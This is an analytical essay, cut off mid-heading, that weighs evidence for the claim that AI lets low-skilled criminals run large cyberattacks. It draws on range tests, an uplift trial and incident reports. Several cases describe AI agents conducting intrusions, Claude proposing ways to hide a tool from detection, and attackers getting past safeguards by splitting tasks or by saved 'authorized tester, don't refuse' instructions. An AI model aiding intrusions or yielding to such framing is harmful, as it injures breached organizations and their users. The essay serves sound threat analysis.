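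Small outlets have an obvious reason to reprint a vendor's press release, because the text is free and finished, and few newsrooms can check a claim about intrusions that only the vendor has investigated. Readers may then find the same warning in several places and take each one for separate confirmation. Comparing the wording of any January reports of Unit 42's claim would help show whether they are independent. Five articles with the same phrases would probably come from one release and be useful mainly for reconstructing it.

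Even outlets that did their own reporting relied on the company's wording and evidence. In August 2026, CyberScoop and Cybersecurity Dive each wrote their own account of Unit 42's latest warning, and both repeated the company's phrase "generational shift". Cybersecurity Dive identified its source as a Palo Alto Networks media briefing in New York. The main evidence came from the company's own tests of frontier models, in which its staff found as many security flaws as would normally take a year to find. Those staff were skilled testers with privileged access to the best models, and the company was forecasting when it extended the result to lone attackers.

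## Which skills does a large attack need, and which can AI supply?

Breaking into many organizations for profit takes about six skills. Attackers have to choose victims worth the effort, find weaknesses in those victims' systems, and write or adapt tools to exploit them. They have to run the intrusion and avoid detection long enough to finish. Then they have to turn their access into money, usually by extorting the victim or selling stolen data, and collect the payment without revealing who they are.

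Even before chatbots, hardly any criminal had to master all six, because other criminals sold several of them as services.

### What criminals could buy before AI

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In the years before ChatGPT, ransomware developers increasingly rented their software out. They maintained it, ran the websites where gangs negotiated and published stolen data, and often helped with payments. Their customers, known as affiliates, broke into victims' networks and usually kept most of the ransom, without needing to write any malware.

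Attackers could also buy access instead of breaking in themselves. Initial access brokers break into organizations and sell the access, often a working login, to other criminals, in many cases for a few thousand dollars or less. Their advertisements tend to list the victim's country, industry and revenue, which also helps buyers choose victims.

These services didn't cover the middle of an attack, when someone had to get from one stolen login to the systems that mattered without the security staff noticing. Gangs tried to teach this, and in 2021 a disgruntled affiliate of the Conti gang leaked the gang's instruction manual. But instructions and rented tools weren't enough for everyone. Britain's National Crime Agency took over the systems of LockBit, a leading ransomware service, in February 2024. The agency identified 194 affiliates, up to 114 of whom had apparently never received a ransom.

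The January claim should be judged against this market, not against a world in which each criminal did everything alone. AI that writes malware or finds a way into a network replaces something criminals could already buy, while AI that runs the intrusion without being detected would supply a skill the market lacks.

### Unit 42's two demonstrations

In May 2025 Unit 42 simulated a ransomware attack that used AI at every stage and went from the first compromise to data theft in 25 minutes. Palo Alto Networks called this a hundredfold increase in speed. The baseline seems to be the average real case of 2024, which took two days, about 115 times as long. But in one in five real cases, attackers had already needed less than an hour, and the simulation was only 2.4 times as fast as a one-hour attack.

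The company described seven specialized agents, covering stages from reconnaissance to exfiltration, each of which would try another route when blocked. It illustrated them with hypothetical scenarios but didn't publish the number of runs, the target's defenses or what its own researchers had done by hand. The simulation is therefore decent evidence that AI can speed up an attack that experts have prepared, but almost no evidence about what beginners could do with AI. Unit 42 drew a modest conclusion at the time, that AI was still amplifying traditional attack techniques and had not fundamentally altered them.

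Unit 42 published a second prototype, Zealot, on 23 April 2026. It attacks cloud systems using a supervising agent, which directs specialist agents in infrastructure, applications and cloud operations and shares what each one learns. According to SC Media's *AI-driven cloud attacks reach 'functional' maturity, says Unit 42*, Zealot needed minimal human guidance to link reconnaissance, exploitation, gaining higher permissions and stealing data. The researchers said the attacks weren't novel, but that AI agents could now orchestrate operations that once required specialized expertise. This argument about skill, which the 2025 post had barely made, came three months after the January claim.

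Heath Renfrow, co-founder of the security company Fenix24, objected that Zealot had used known techniques "against a pre-weakened environment", with a clear objective and sufficient tools. Unit 42's staff had supplied all of these, so the prototype did not have to find a worthwhile target or break into one that had no easy way in. Kevin Surace, chair of the security company TokenCore, was more worried, because plenty of real cloud systems contain ordinary configuration mistakes. Both points can be true, and how much the prototype would help a criminal depends on how closely its target resembled the systems that organizations run.

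### The UK government's network tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published more detailed results and doesn't sell cyber defenses. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has a model attack them without human help.

The Last Ones, one of AISI's test ranges, simulates a small, weakly defended network with a planted route through it. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human professional about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next-best model, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten. When Unit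 42 made its claim in January, no model that AISI had tested could complete even this easy range without help.

By November, AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberately planted attack route. AISI gave the models only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

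OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

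Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes how both Astra models went beyond known methods by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. So the models needed no expert help with two of the six skills, writing tools and running an intrusion. They also found weaknesses that nobody had planted, though they had one piece of luck.

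A configuration mistake in the range's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They had no passwords, but otherwise they started roughly where an attacker who had bought access from a broker would. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models could have broken in from outside. That matters less for its relevance to crime, because criminals have been able to buy initial access for years.

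A more serious limitation is that Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems and responds to attacks. Nobody would cut a model off during the 15 hours, however conspicuous its activity. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on 22 short tasks covering evasion, network attacks, and finding and exploiting weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once, but solving a task once is little evidence that it could stay hidden from a live security team. In harder tests on real software and hardware, it succeeded in 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither it nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any in the top tier.

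AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards and one of Windows' protections for stored passwords, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a small network gives an attacker fewer ways in but is also easier to navigate. Some of the limits could have made the models look weaker than they are, since AISI expects that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human steering the agent could improve the results.

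The test also ended at administrative control. It didn't require the models to pick a profitable victim, decide which data would do the most damage if leaked, or negotiate a payment. Unit 42 said in 2025 that extortionists were already using AI to negotiate across language barriers, so AI probably helps there too, but the network tests don't measure it.

### Do people attack better with AI?

AISI did not measure how much the models in Zero Energy would help a human attacker. Measuring that directly takes a controlled trial. An autonomous run is still relevant, because if a model needs only an objective, a novice can type one. But AISI's engineers had also connected the model to its tools and kept it running.

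The largest such trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, the month of Unit 42's claim. AISI commissioned it from RAND, an American research organization, to find out whether AI helps lower-skilled attackers. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND randomly assigned half of them to work with AI tools and half to work without.

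The trial found no statistically significant uplift. Participants generally struggled even with AI, and almost never solved the harder challenges. A trial of this size can miss a modest benefit, so AI may still have helped them. But the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that criminals no longer needed special skills. If AI had removed that barrier by January, people with AI should have regularly solved the harder challenges.

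RAND's own researchers soon thought the result was out of date. In June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with human performance and concluded that the AI of April 2026 made these abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. That is a reasonable inference from what the agents could do, but the study didn't test novices again, and a person who can't tell when an agent has gone wrong may get less out of it than a researcher does.

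The clearest positive result comes from a Chinese study of penetration testers, people who attack networks with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 participants in 20 pairs, mainly by experience. Only one person in each pair, chosen at random, could use an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a network with an exposed outer zone and several internal ones.

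Thirteen of the 20 people with AI got results on internal systems, compared with three of the 20 without. Experts scored each participant's findings by severity, and the average score was 66 with AI and 27 without. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Yu and colleagues gave the AI group an agent that used a fairly cheap model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so this uplift did not depend on the most capable AI available.

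However, all 40 participants broke into the outer zone, including the 20 who worked unaided, so the results apply much more to people with some ability than to complete beginners. The best individual score, 158, went to someone without AI. When the researchers ran the same agent alone for the same time, it scored 76, better than the average participant in either group, but never reached an internal system. The people using AI intervened 1,131 times, about once every eight and a half minutes each, and most often in the later stages of the intrusion. In nearly half of the interventions, they told the agent what to do next. With this model, success in the part of the attack that criminals couldn't buy seems to have depended on human judgment.

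AI also made the testers less careful. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI attacked systems outside the permitted area, compared with two of those without it. Criminals have no permitted area, but the same carelessness could expose an attacker who is trying to stay hidden.

Results from a hacking contest are harder to interpret. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't, over three days and 36 challenges. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. Some of the weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower because they couldn't check the AI's results or get it out of unproductive loops. But Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* also reports that AI teams solved a larger share of the challenges by 3.2 to 1 overall and only 1.7 to 1 among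 the top 5%, so by that measure AI helped the strongest teams least. The teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed in other ways too.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed just one student, who had no hacking experience and used an AI agent on similar challenges. The study can show how a beginner learns with AI, but with one student and no comparison group, it can't estimate uplift.

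The RAND trial is the best evidence on novices, but the models it tested are now well behind, so it still needs to be repeated with the models of late 2026.

### How reliability turns into scale

Every stage of a multi-stage attack has to work, so small differences in reliability compound. Suppose an attack has six stages, the five stages of an intrusion followed by extortion, and each succeeds half the time, independently of the others. The chance of completing all six is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. An attacker who tries 30 targets can expect about 0.5 complete attacks, and will more often than not end up with none.

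| Success at each stage | Chance of completing all six | Expected full intrusions from 30 targets | Targets needed for 7.9 full intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.5 | 503 |
| 80% | 26.2% | 7.9 | 30 |
| 95% | 73.5% | 22.1 | 11 |

Raising the success rate at each stage from 50% to 80% multiplies the expected number of victims by almost 17. At 50%, the attacker would need about 503 targets to expect as many victims. In this simple model, four successes from 30 targets, the most anyone has reported for GTG-1002, would correspond to a success rate of about 71% at each stage.

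The AISI results show a similar effect. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and equally hard, a model would need about 96% reliability at each step to finish three times in ten, and about 98% to finish six times in ten. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks. This is one reason models can seem to go quite suddenly from failing at whole attacks to completing them. AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

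An attacker can make up for an unreliable agent by making many attempts, if each one is cheap. The median cost of a successful run on Zero Energy was $168. At that price, 503 attempts would cost about $84,500 and 30 would cost about $5,000. Spending the larger sum could still be worthwhile for an extortionist who doesn't care which companies pay, but not for a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry. Human time may be a tighter limit than money. If an operator had to spend half an hour checking the agent's work on each target, 503 targets would take more than 250 hours.

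Independence is a poor assumption for several reasons, some of which raise the estimate and some of which lower it. Organizations differ, and one with weak passwords often has weak monitoring too. Suppose half of the 30 targets are soft, with 80% success at every stage, and half are hard, with 20%. The average is still 50%, but the attacker can expect 3.9 full intrusions instead of 0.5, nearly all of them against soft targets. Agents can also try again. Two independent attempts at each stage would raise the success rate per stage from 50% to 75%, and the expected number of full intrusions from 0.5 to 5.3.

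Retries can also backfire, because a failed attempt may alert defenders, who then block every later stage. An early mistake can also carry forward, such as when an agent invents a password and bases its next steps on it. A model attacking 30 organizations has the same weaknesses in every attack. This doesn't change the expected number of successes, but it makes the actual number vary more, with many victims if the method works and perhaps none if it doesn't.

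### Which models can a criminal get?

Developers keep some of their most capable hacking models from the general public and give early access to selected organizations, including Palo Alto Networks. In April, *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (Klarich, 2026) predicted that models with deep cybersecurity abilities would be commonplace within six months. The article also announced a Palo Alto Networks product, but its forecast turned out to be fairly accurate. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that beat Zero Energy, to paying ChatGPT users and software developers.

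The public version comes with the safeguards that AISI had switched off. OpenAI reports that in tests of attempts to get around them, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, but an intrusion takes many requests, and each refusal could draw attention to the account. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky and, according to Thesis9, reserves a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security professionals. Safeguards are probably a bigger obstacle for a beginner than for an expert, who can divide the work into innocent-looking pieces, as GTG-1002 did.

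Some criminals get access to commercial models through resellers. In November the NCSC said that attackers were combining widely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). An API is the connection through which software uses a model, and a criminal who buys access from a reseller doesn't have to open an account that the developer could trace or ban.

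Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, have no such account. AISI found that they trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that they cost much less to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards. If that lag had held, an open-weight equal of April's Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026, and an equal of GPT-6.2 Astra would follow in spring or early summer 2027. But AISI based its estimate on progress up to February and warned that the estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that began with Mythos Preview.

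The Chinese company Moonshot tried to make its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking by removing cyberattack material from its training, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. Much of what makes a model good at attacking networks, such as programming and persistence with long tasks, also makes it good at ordinary work, so a developer can't remove it without damaging the product. Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), and anyone with suitable data and hardware can now try to train the missing material back in.

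## Have low-skilled criminals carried out large attacks with AI?

Participants in RAND's trial had to work on the challenges the researchers set. Criminals can give up on a difficult target and try another, so someone who would do badly in a trial might still break into many organizations. One attacker was doing roughly that in January 2026, when Unit 42 made its claim.

### The FortiGate campaign

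Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls sit between an organization's network and the internet. In AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reported that a Russian-speaking attacker had broken into more than 600 of these devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. Amazon's investigators thought the attacker was probably one person or a small group, wanted money and had no known link to a state.

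The attacker scanned the internet for FortiGate login pages that administrators had left exposed, then tried commonly reused passwords on them. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the devices. The method worked because some owners had weak passwords and required only a password to log in.

Each device's configuration file gave the attacker passwords and a detailed description of the network behind the firewall. Scripts written with AI decoded and sorted these files. The attacker then used the passwords to enter internal networks, mapped them with another AI-written tool and tried to take over the central directory, which controls the accounts on a company's network. This worked at several organizations, and the attacker copied all the credentials in the directory. The attacker also targeted backup servers. Ransomware gangs often do this so that victims can't restore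 their files after the gang locks them, but Amazon didn't report that this attacker deployed ransomware.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. The Record noted that Amazon did not name them. One wrote most of the tools and the attack plans, which included time estimates and expected success rates. The attacker used another for help inside particular networks. In one case, the attacker gave it a victim's full internal layout, including working passwords, and asked how to reach the remaining systems. Amazon thought so much custom software would normally indicate a well-resourced development team.

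Amazon's assessment of the attacker's skill is more reliable than most because its investigators had the attacker's files. The attacker had left plans, source code and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. Amazon rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium. The attacker could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks, but couldn't compile custom attack code, work out why an attempt had failed or improvise when the plan didn't work.

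The attacker's notes are better evidence for that rating than the tools are. The tools had redundant comments and showed more work on formatting than on function. Both are typical of AI-written code, and a skilled programmer in a hurry could have accepted the same code from the same model. The notes record repeated failures that a more capable person might have got around. Cybersecurity Dive took these failures as evidence of "novice status", which goes further than Amazon did, since someone who can already run standard hacking tools is ahead of a complete beginner.

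The attacker largely failed against well-defended targets. The notes describe patched services, closed connections, and attack code that didn't work on the victim's version of the operating system. The final assessment of one organization the attacker had entered described its most important systems as "well-protected". The attacker usually moved on to an easier victim.

The figure of 600 is a count of devices, and Amazon found clusters of them that seemed to belong to a single large organization or to a company managing firewalls for its clients. Amazon didn't say how many organizations were affected, only that the attacker took over the directories of "multiple" ones. In most of the 600 cases, the attacker may have gone no further than the device.

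It's also doubtful that the first step, guessing passwords, needed AI. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders by trying about 60 default usernames and passwords. AI probably made more difference when the FortiGate attacker broke into a different company network behind each device, which Mirai's makers didn't have to do. Amazon's judgment that the operation would once have required a larger and more skilled team is plausible for the work inside the networks, but much less so for the password guessing.

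Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that AI is rapidly changing the gap between what people know how to do and what they are able to do. One reader strongly disagreed, replying that the problem was scale, since badly secured devices are dangerous whoever takes them over. The FortiGate campaign supports both views. The attacker did things they didn't understand well enough to fix, and could do them in 55 countries only because so many firewalls had weak passwords.

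### Missing skills and missing staff

In August 2025, before the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic published two quite different cases that people often cite for the same argument.

The first case involved a data extortionist whom Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) calls GTG-2002. The attacker used Claude Code against at least 17 organizations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude searched for exposed systems, collected credentials and helped the attacker spread through networks. It also read stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000. When security software caught Claude's first attempts to disguise a tool, Claude suggested other ways to hide it.

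This was a large operation for one person, but Anthropic gave little evidence that the person lacked skill, so the case better supports the claim that AI replaces staff than the claim that it replaces expertise. The attacker had given Claude a file of preferred methods, including several techniques for stealing credentials and a seven-step checklist for each new network. An experienced intruder could have written that file, although the attacker might also have copied it or asked a model for it. Anthropic wrote that such attacks would be "more difficult and time-consuming" for an individual to carry out manually, but it did not say that this individual couldn't have done it.

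The lack of skill is much clearer in the second case. A seller in the UK, GTG-5004, had been advertising ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025, for $400 to $1,200 depending on the package. Anthropic found that the seller seemed unable to write the encryption, evade security software or fix problems without Claude. But Anthropic didn't identify any victims of this ransomware. AI had only added a seller to an existing market.

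The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows internals well and used Claude to build malware faster. Anthropic put "no-code malware" in the headings of both cases, although only the British seller seemed unable to code. Their conversations with Claude showed the difference, but a victim examining the finished software might never have noticed it.

Anthropic's most detailed evidence of AI replacing skill comes from employment fraud rather than network intrusions. North Korean workers using false identities held programming jobs at Western companies while asking Claude to explain simple code and the smiley faces in colleagues' messages. The regime previously needed years to train such workers. However, an employer usually wants a new programmer's work to succeed and will explain what is wrong with it, which is help an intruder doesn't get from the people defending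 a network.

The case that best supports Unit 42's January claim became public in mid-2026. Researchers at OALABS, a malware analysis group, recovered the whole working directory of an attacker who had used two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to break into at least 14 companies. According to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, the attacker gave vague instructions, and the agents did the reconnaissance, wrote the attack code and collected the data. The models' safeguards did little to stop this.

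This attacker gave vague instructions, as a lazy expert might, but he also made mistakes that an expert would be unlikely to make. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that he asked Claude to improve his résumé, which included his full name, location and education. He later confirmed his home internet address to the agent while checking whether someone had hacked one of his own machines. The researchers think he is a young man in Addis Ababa. Unlike the GTG-2002 case, this one has both good evidence that the attacker was inexperienced and a substantial number of successful intrusions, and the logs show that the AI did the technical work.

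### The attacks in Latin America

The breach of nine Mexican government agencies, which Check Point cited in its warning about lone criminals, was larger. It ran from December 2025 to mid-February 2026, and the security company Gambit reported that the attackers took data on 195 million identities, according to Live Science. That is about one and a half times Mexico's population, so the records must include duplicates, dead people or foreigners.

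The evidence about the attackers' skill supports the claim less. Live Science described a small group, while *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) described a single hacker, and nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Claude and GPT-4.1 did the vast majority of the technical work, but according to Cybersecurity Dive, Gambit also found that the attackers had broken into several of the victims manually. They evidently had some skill of their own, though AI may have let them do far more than they could have done without it.

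The attackers did lack expertise in industrial control systems, and their attack on a water utility in the Monterrey area shows how far AI could supply it. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attackers, who had shown no meaningful knowledge of these systems, asked Claude to explore the utility's office network in January. Claude recognized, as a specialist might, that one server was a possible route to the equipment that runs the water and drainage system. It studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attackers reached the control systems.

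Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* covers the same Mexican campaign and reports that the attackers compromised six government bodies between 27 December and 4 January. These six presumably overlap with Gambit's nine, so adding the two counts would exaggerate the damage. The attackers supervised Claude and interrupted it when it went in the wrong direction. They failed against some organizations, where the agent found no way to spread beyond the system it had entered.

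On 3 September, Unit 42 published its own investigation of attacks in the region, which it divided into two campaigns. One targeted a transportation organization, ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador, and the other targeted Brazilian financial companies. Unit 42 connected the first campaign to Gambit's findings. The second involved the same unusual tool for relaying traffic that Trend Micro had found in Brazil. The companies' reports therefore probably describe two sets of attackers in total, not four.

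Unit 42's main evidence that the attackers had limited skill was their trial and error. During an intrusion in April, attackers in the Mexican campaign repeatedly failed to copy password databases and ran a series of numbered scripts to try to fix the problem. They eventually succeeded, and Unit 42 concluded that AI had provided the workaround. In Brazil, attackers tried to install nine versions of their relay tool in about two hours.

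Repeated, numbered attempts are weak evidence of AI use, because human programmers number their drafts too. Unit 42 had better evidence in the Mexican campaign, where the attackers' server also ran a chat interface for several AI models. Neither group appears to have been complete beginners. Unit 42 described the Brazilian attackers as capable of deploying custom malware, and the attackers in Mexico got into the network before they got stuck on the data. In both campaigns, AI seems to have helped most with troubleshooting, when the attackers would otherwise have run out of ideas.

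### Turning access into money

Uren notes that both the Mexican hacker and the one in Ethiopia had trouble making money from their access. The OALABS logs contain no confirmation that the hacker in Ethiopia earned anything from the 14 companies. Anthropic reported GTG-2002's demands but no payments, and Amazon reported no income for the FortiGate attackers. Victims often keep payments secret, so some may have paid, but none of these cases shows that an unskilled person profited from a large attack.

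In Unit 42's "vibe extortion" case from February 2026, a drunk extortionist had already stolen sensitive data but had no plan for getting paid until a language model wrote one, Palo Alto Networks said. Unit 42 concluded that AI had made the attacker look professional enough to be dangerous, but no smarter. The company didn't say that AI had helped with the theft or that the victim paid, and the case involved only one attacker, so it is very weak evidence about large attacks.

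The same incident report describes another case that is better evidence about skill. An employee used their company's AI assistant to research its internal systems, write a program to overload them and correct errors as they came up. Unit 42 judged that the employee probably couldn't have attacked the core systems as effectively without the assistant. But an insider starts with a working login and some knowledge of the company, both of which an outside criminal has to obtain.

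In July, security company Sysdig found that a language model had run an entire ransomware attack, which Sysdig called JADEPUFFER. The technical parts worked well, according to Uren. But the software neither stored nor sent the keys needed to unlock the victim's files, so paying the ransom wouldn't have recovered them. The payment address in the ransom note was also a sample from Bitcoin's documentation. An experienced extortionist would probably have noticed both mistakes before the attack began.

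Established criminals have used AI differently. FulcrumSec, an extortion group that began in about September 2025, claims to have breached 25 organizations by simple means such as exposed passwords and unpatched software. It uses AI agents to work out what stolen data is worth, but Uren writes that it doesn't need AI to hack. In June it demanded $25 million from the drug company Novo Nordisk. If the group's count is right, it reached more organizations than the attackers in the OALABS and GTG-2002 cases did, though over many more months.

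This fits the argument in *Beyond the Hype*, by the British defense think tank RUSI, that criminals usually innovate when they lose a source of income, not simply because a new technology appears. Payment rates in data extortion have been falling. FulcrumSec responded by putting more pressure on each victim, while the ransomware groups INC and Lynx are linked to an AI-driven campaign that harvested passwords, giving them more victims to extort. Such groups are adding AI to extortion businesses that already had ways to collect payment.

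Other attackers try several kinds of crime. Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities*, published on 21 October 2026, describes one who got around AI safety controls to coordinate credential theft, plan internet telephone fraud and copy databases. Someone who tries three kinds of crime has a better chance of finding one that pays. But that is different from attacking hundreds of organizations, and planning a fraud is much easier than collecting the proceeds.

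Trend Micro found another low-skilled attacker who combined hacking with financial fraud. He got Google's Gemini to save instructions that described him as an authorized security tester and told it not to refuse on ethical grounds, and the software reloaded them at the start of each session. He obtained administrator logins for 29 websites and reached about 17,000 subscribers with a scheme to inflate an asset's price and then sell. Persuading a large audience may suit an unskilled criminal better than extortion, because language models write fluently and the victims have no security team.

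### Which attackers do investigators see?

Nearly all the detailed evidence about these attackers comes from their own carelessness. Amazon found the FortiGate attacker's files on an open server, and Trend Micro could read the Mexican attackers' conversations with Claude because they had misconfigured their server. OALABS had the Ethiopian attacker's working directory. Unit 42 advises defenders that the security mistakes of less skilled attackers "remain the most reliable way to track and dismantle their operations".

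If investigators find attackers through files they expose by mistake, unskilled people could be heavily overrepresented in the known cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 criminals use AI to attack networks, of whom 40 are unskilled and 160 skilled. Half of the unskilled ones expose their files, but only one in 20 of the skilled ones does. Investigators would then find 20 unskilled attackers and eight skilled ones, so unskilled people would make up about 71% of the known cases but only 20% of all the attackers. Nobody knows the real numbers, so we can't use the known cases to estimate what share of AI-assisted attackers lack skill.

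Carelessness is also an imperfect sign of inexperience, because someone skilled at breaking into other people's systems can be bad at protecting their own. In the DeepSeek campaign that Unit 42 disclosed in August, investigators saw the attacker's files only because the attacker made a single mistake, according to Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack*. Yet Unit 42 found that the campaign's confirmed impact came from the attacker's manual work.

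Investigators who work from the victim's end may mistake a beginner for a professional, because AI can give an unskilled attacker tidy scripts, fluent messages and a sensible plan. In its February report, Unit 42 acknowledged that much of attackers' use of AI takes place on their own infrastructure, where the company can't directly observe it. Unit 42 could therefore have recorded some novices' attacks as the work of professionals.

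AI developers can read the requests of attackers who use their services, but they still miss some misuse. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a skilled Chinese attacker who used Claude in nearly every stage of a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. Anthropic found this attacker through a one-off search, not routine monitoring. A competent attacker who ran an open-weight model on a well-secured computer would probably not appear in any developer's records or on any exposed server.

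Skilled criminals may also have been slower to start using AI. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that restricted access, high costs and little reason to change their tactics had held criminals back, and that these barriers were beginning to fall by July. A gang that already makes money by familiar methods has less to gain from an unreliable agent than a beginner who can't break in without one. Skilled attackers may therefore be scarce among the known cases partly because fewer of them were using AI.

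Published cases also leave out novices who failed. If someone spends a week with an AI agent and never gets into a network, there is no victim to report it and probably nothing for a security company to publish. The 14 companies in the OALABS case show that an inexperienced person can succeed, but we don't know how many others tried. RAND's trial counted the people who failed, so its finding of no clear benefit is compatible with the OALABS case.

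### Wide reach, limited depth

By the middle of 2026, AI had let at least one plainly inexperienced person break into more than a dozen companies, and a person or small group of modest ability reach several hundred FortiGate firewalls. Neither case was public when Unit 42 made its claim in January, and the FortiGate campaign was just beginning. The claim has proved more accurate about the breadth of attacks than the evidence available at the time justified. But it overstates the case by saying that criminals need no special skills, since most of the attackers in the larger cases had some.

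The company was more careful in its incident report, published weeks after the claim. It wrote that AI reduces the skill needed to produce convincing messages and working code but "is not an attacker 'easy button'".

The evidence on depth is less favorable to the attackers. Patched software stopped the FortiGate attacker, a password protected the Monterrey control systems, and Trend Micro saw AI agents find no way forward in well-configured networks. The selection problem matters more here than it does for breadth. One well-documented case is enough to show that a novice can do something, but failures by careless people don't prove that AI fails against good defenses, because a skilled attacker who used AI to get through them might not have left evidence.

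The models have also improved since the FortiGate campaign and the thefts from the Mexican agencies ended in February. The models that beat AISI's hardened network in November might have got past some of the obstacles that stopped these attackers, but none of the cases here tests that.

Many criminals may not need much skill to break in, because they can skip well-defended companies and look for one with a reused password. Unit 42 found that preventable gaps materially helped the intruder in more than 90% of the breaches it investigated in 2025. An attacker who gives up at the first serious obstacle can therefore still find many victims, although getting any of them to pay takes skills that the known novices haven't shown.

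## How much do human attackers still do?

Most of the attackers in those cases kept making decisions while the AI worked. The people who broke into the Mexican agencies interrupted Claude when it went in the wrong direction, and the FortiGate attacker asked an AI service how to reach the remaining systems in a victim's network. The January claim, by contrast, describes attacks that are "fully AI-driven".

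An AI can do nearly all the typing in an attack while a person makes every choice, so it makes sense to sort attacks by who decides what. A simple scale has four levels:

1. AI advises. A person asks a model for a plan, an explanation or some text, and does everything else.
2. AI carries out steps on request. The model writes a script or runs a scan, and the person looks at the result and decides what to do next.
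3. AI runs the attack under supervision. A person chooses the victim and the goal, and the agent chooses the steps. The person can approve, correct or stop it.
4. AI runs the attack from target choice to result. A person gives at most a general aim, and the agent finds victims, breaks in and brings back data or money.

An attack is "fully AI-driven" in the ordinary sense only if AI runs all of it, from choosing the target to producing the result, though people sometimes use the phrase loosely for attacks that humans supervise.

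The drunk extortionist in Unit 42's February case got advice from AI. The FortiGate attacker also had it write tools. The young man whose files OALABS recovered left nearly all the technical choices to his agents, so his attacks count as supervised, though he supervised them poorly. GTG-1002 had more capable people in that role. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a think tank's analysis of the GTG-1002 campaign, also calls them supervisors.

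Most criminal use of AI is probably still at the lower levels. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's summary of its study of 832 banned accounts, reports that 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to write malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it to help with lateral movement. The 6.5% figure may be too low, because Anthropic can't see what the same people did with other companies' models.

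### Spying on government servers

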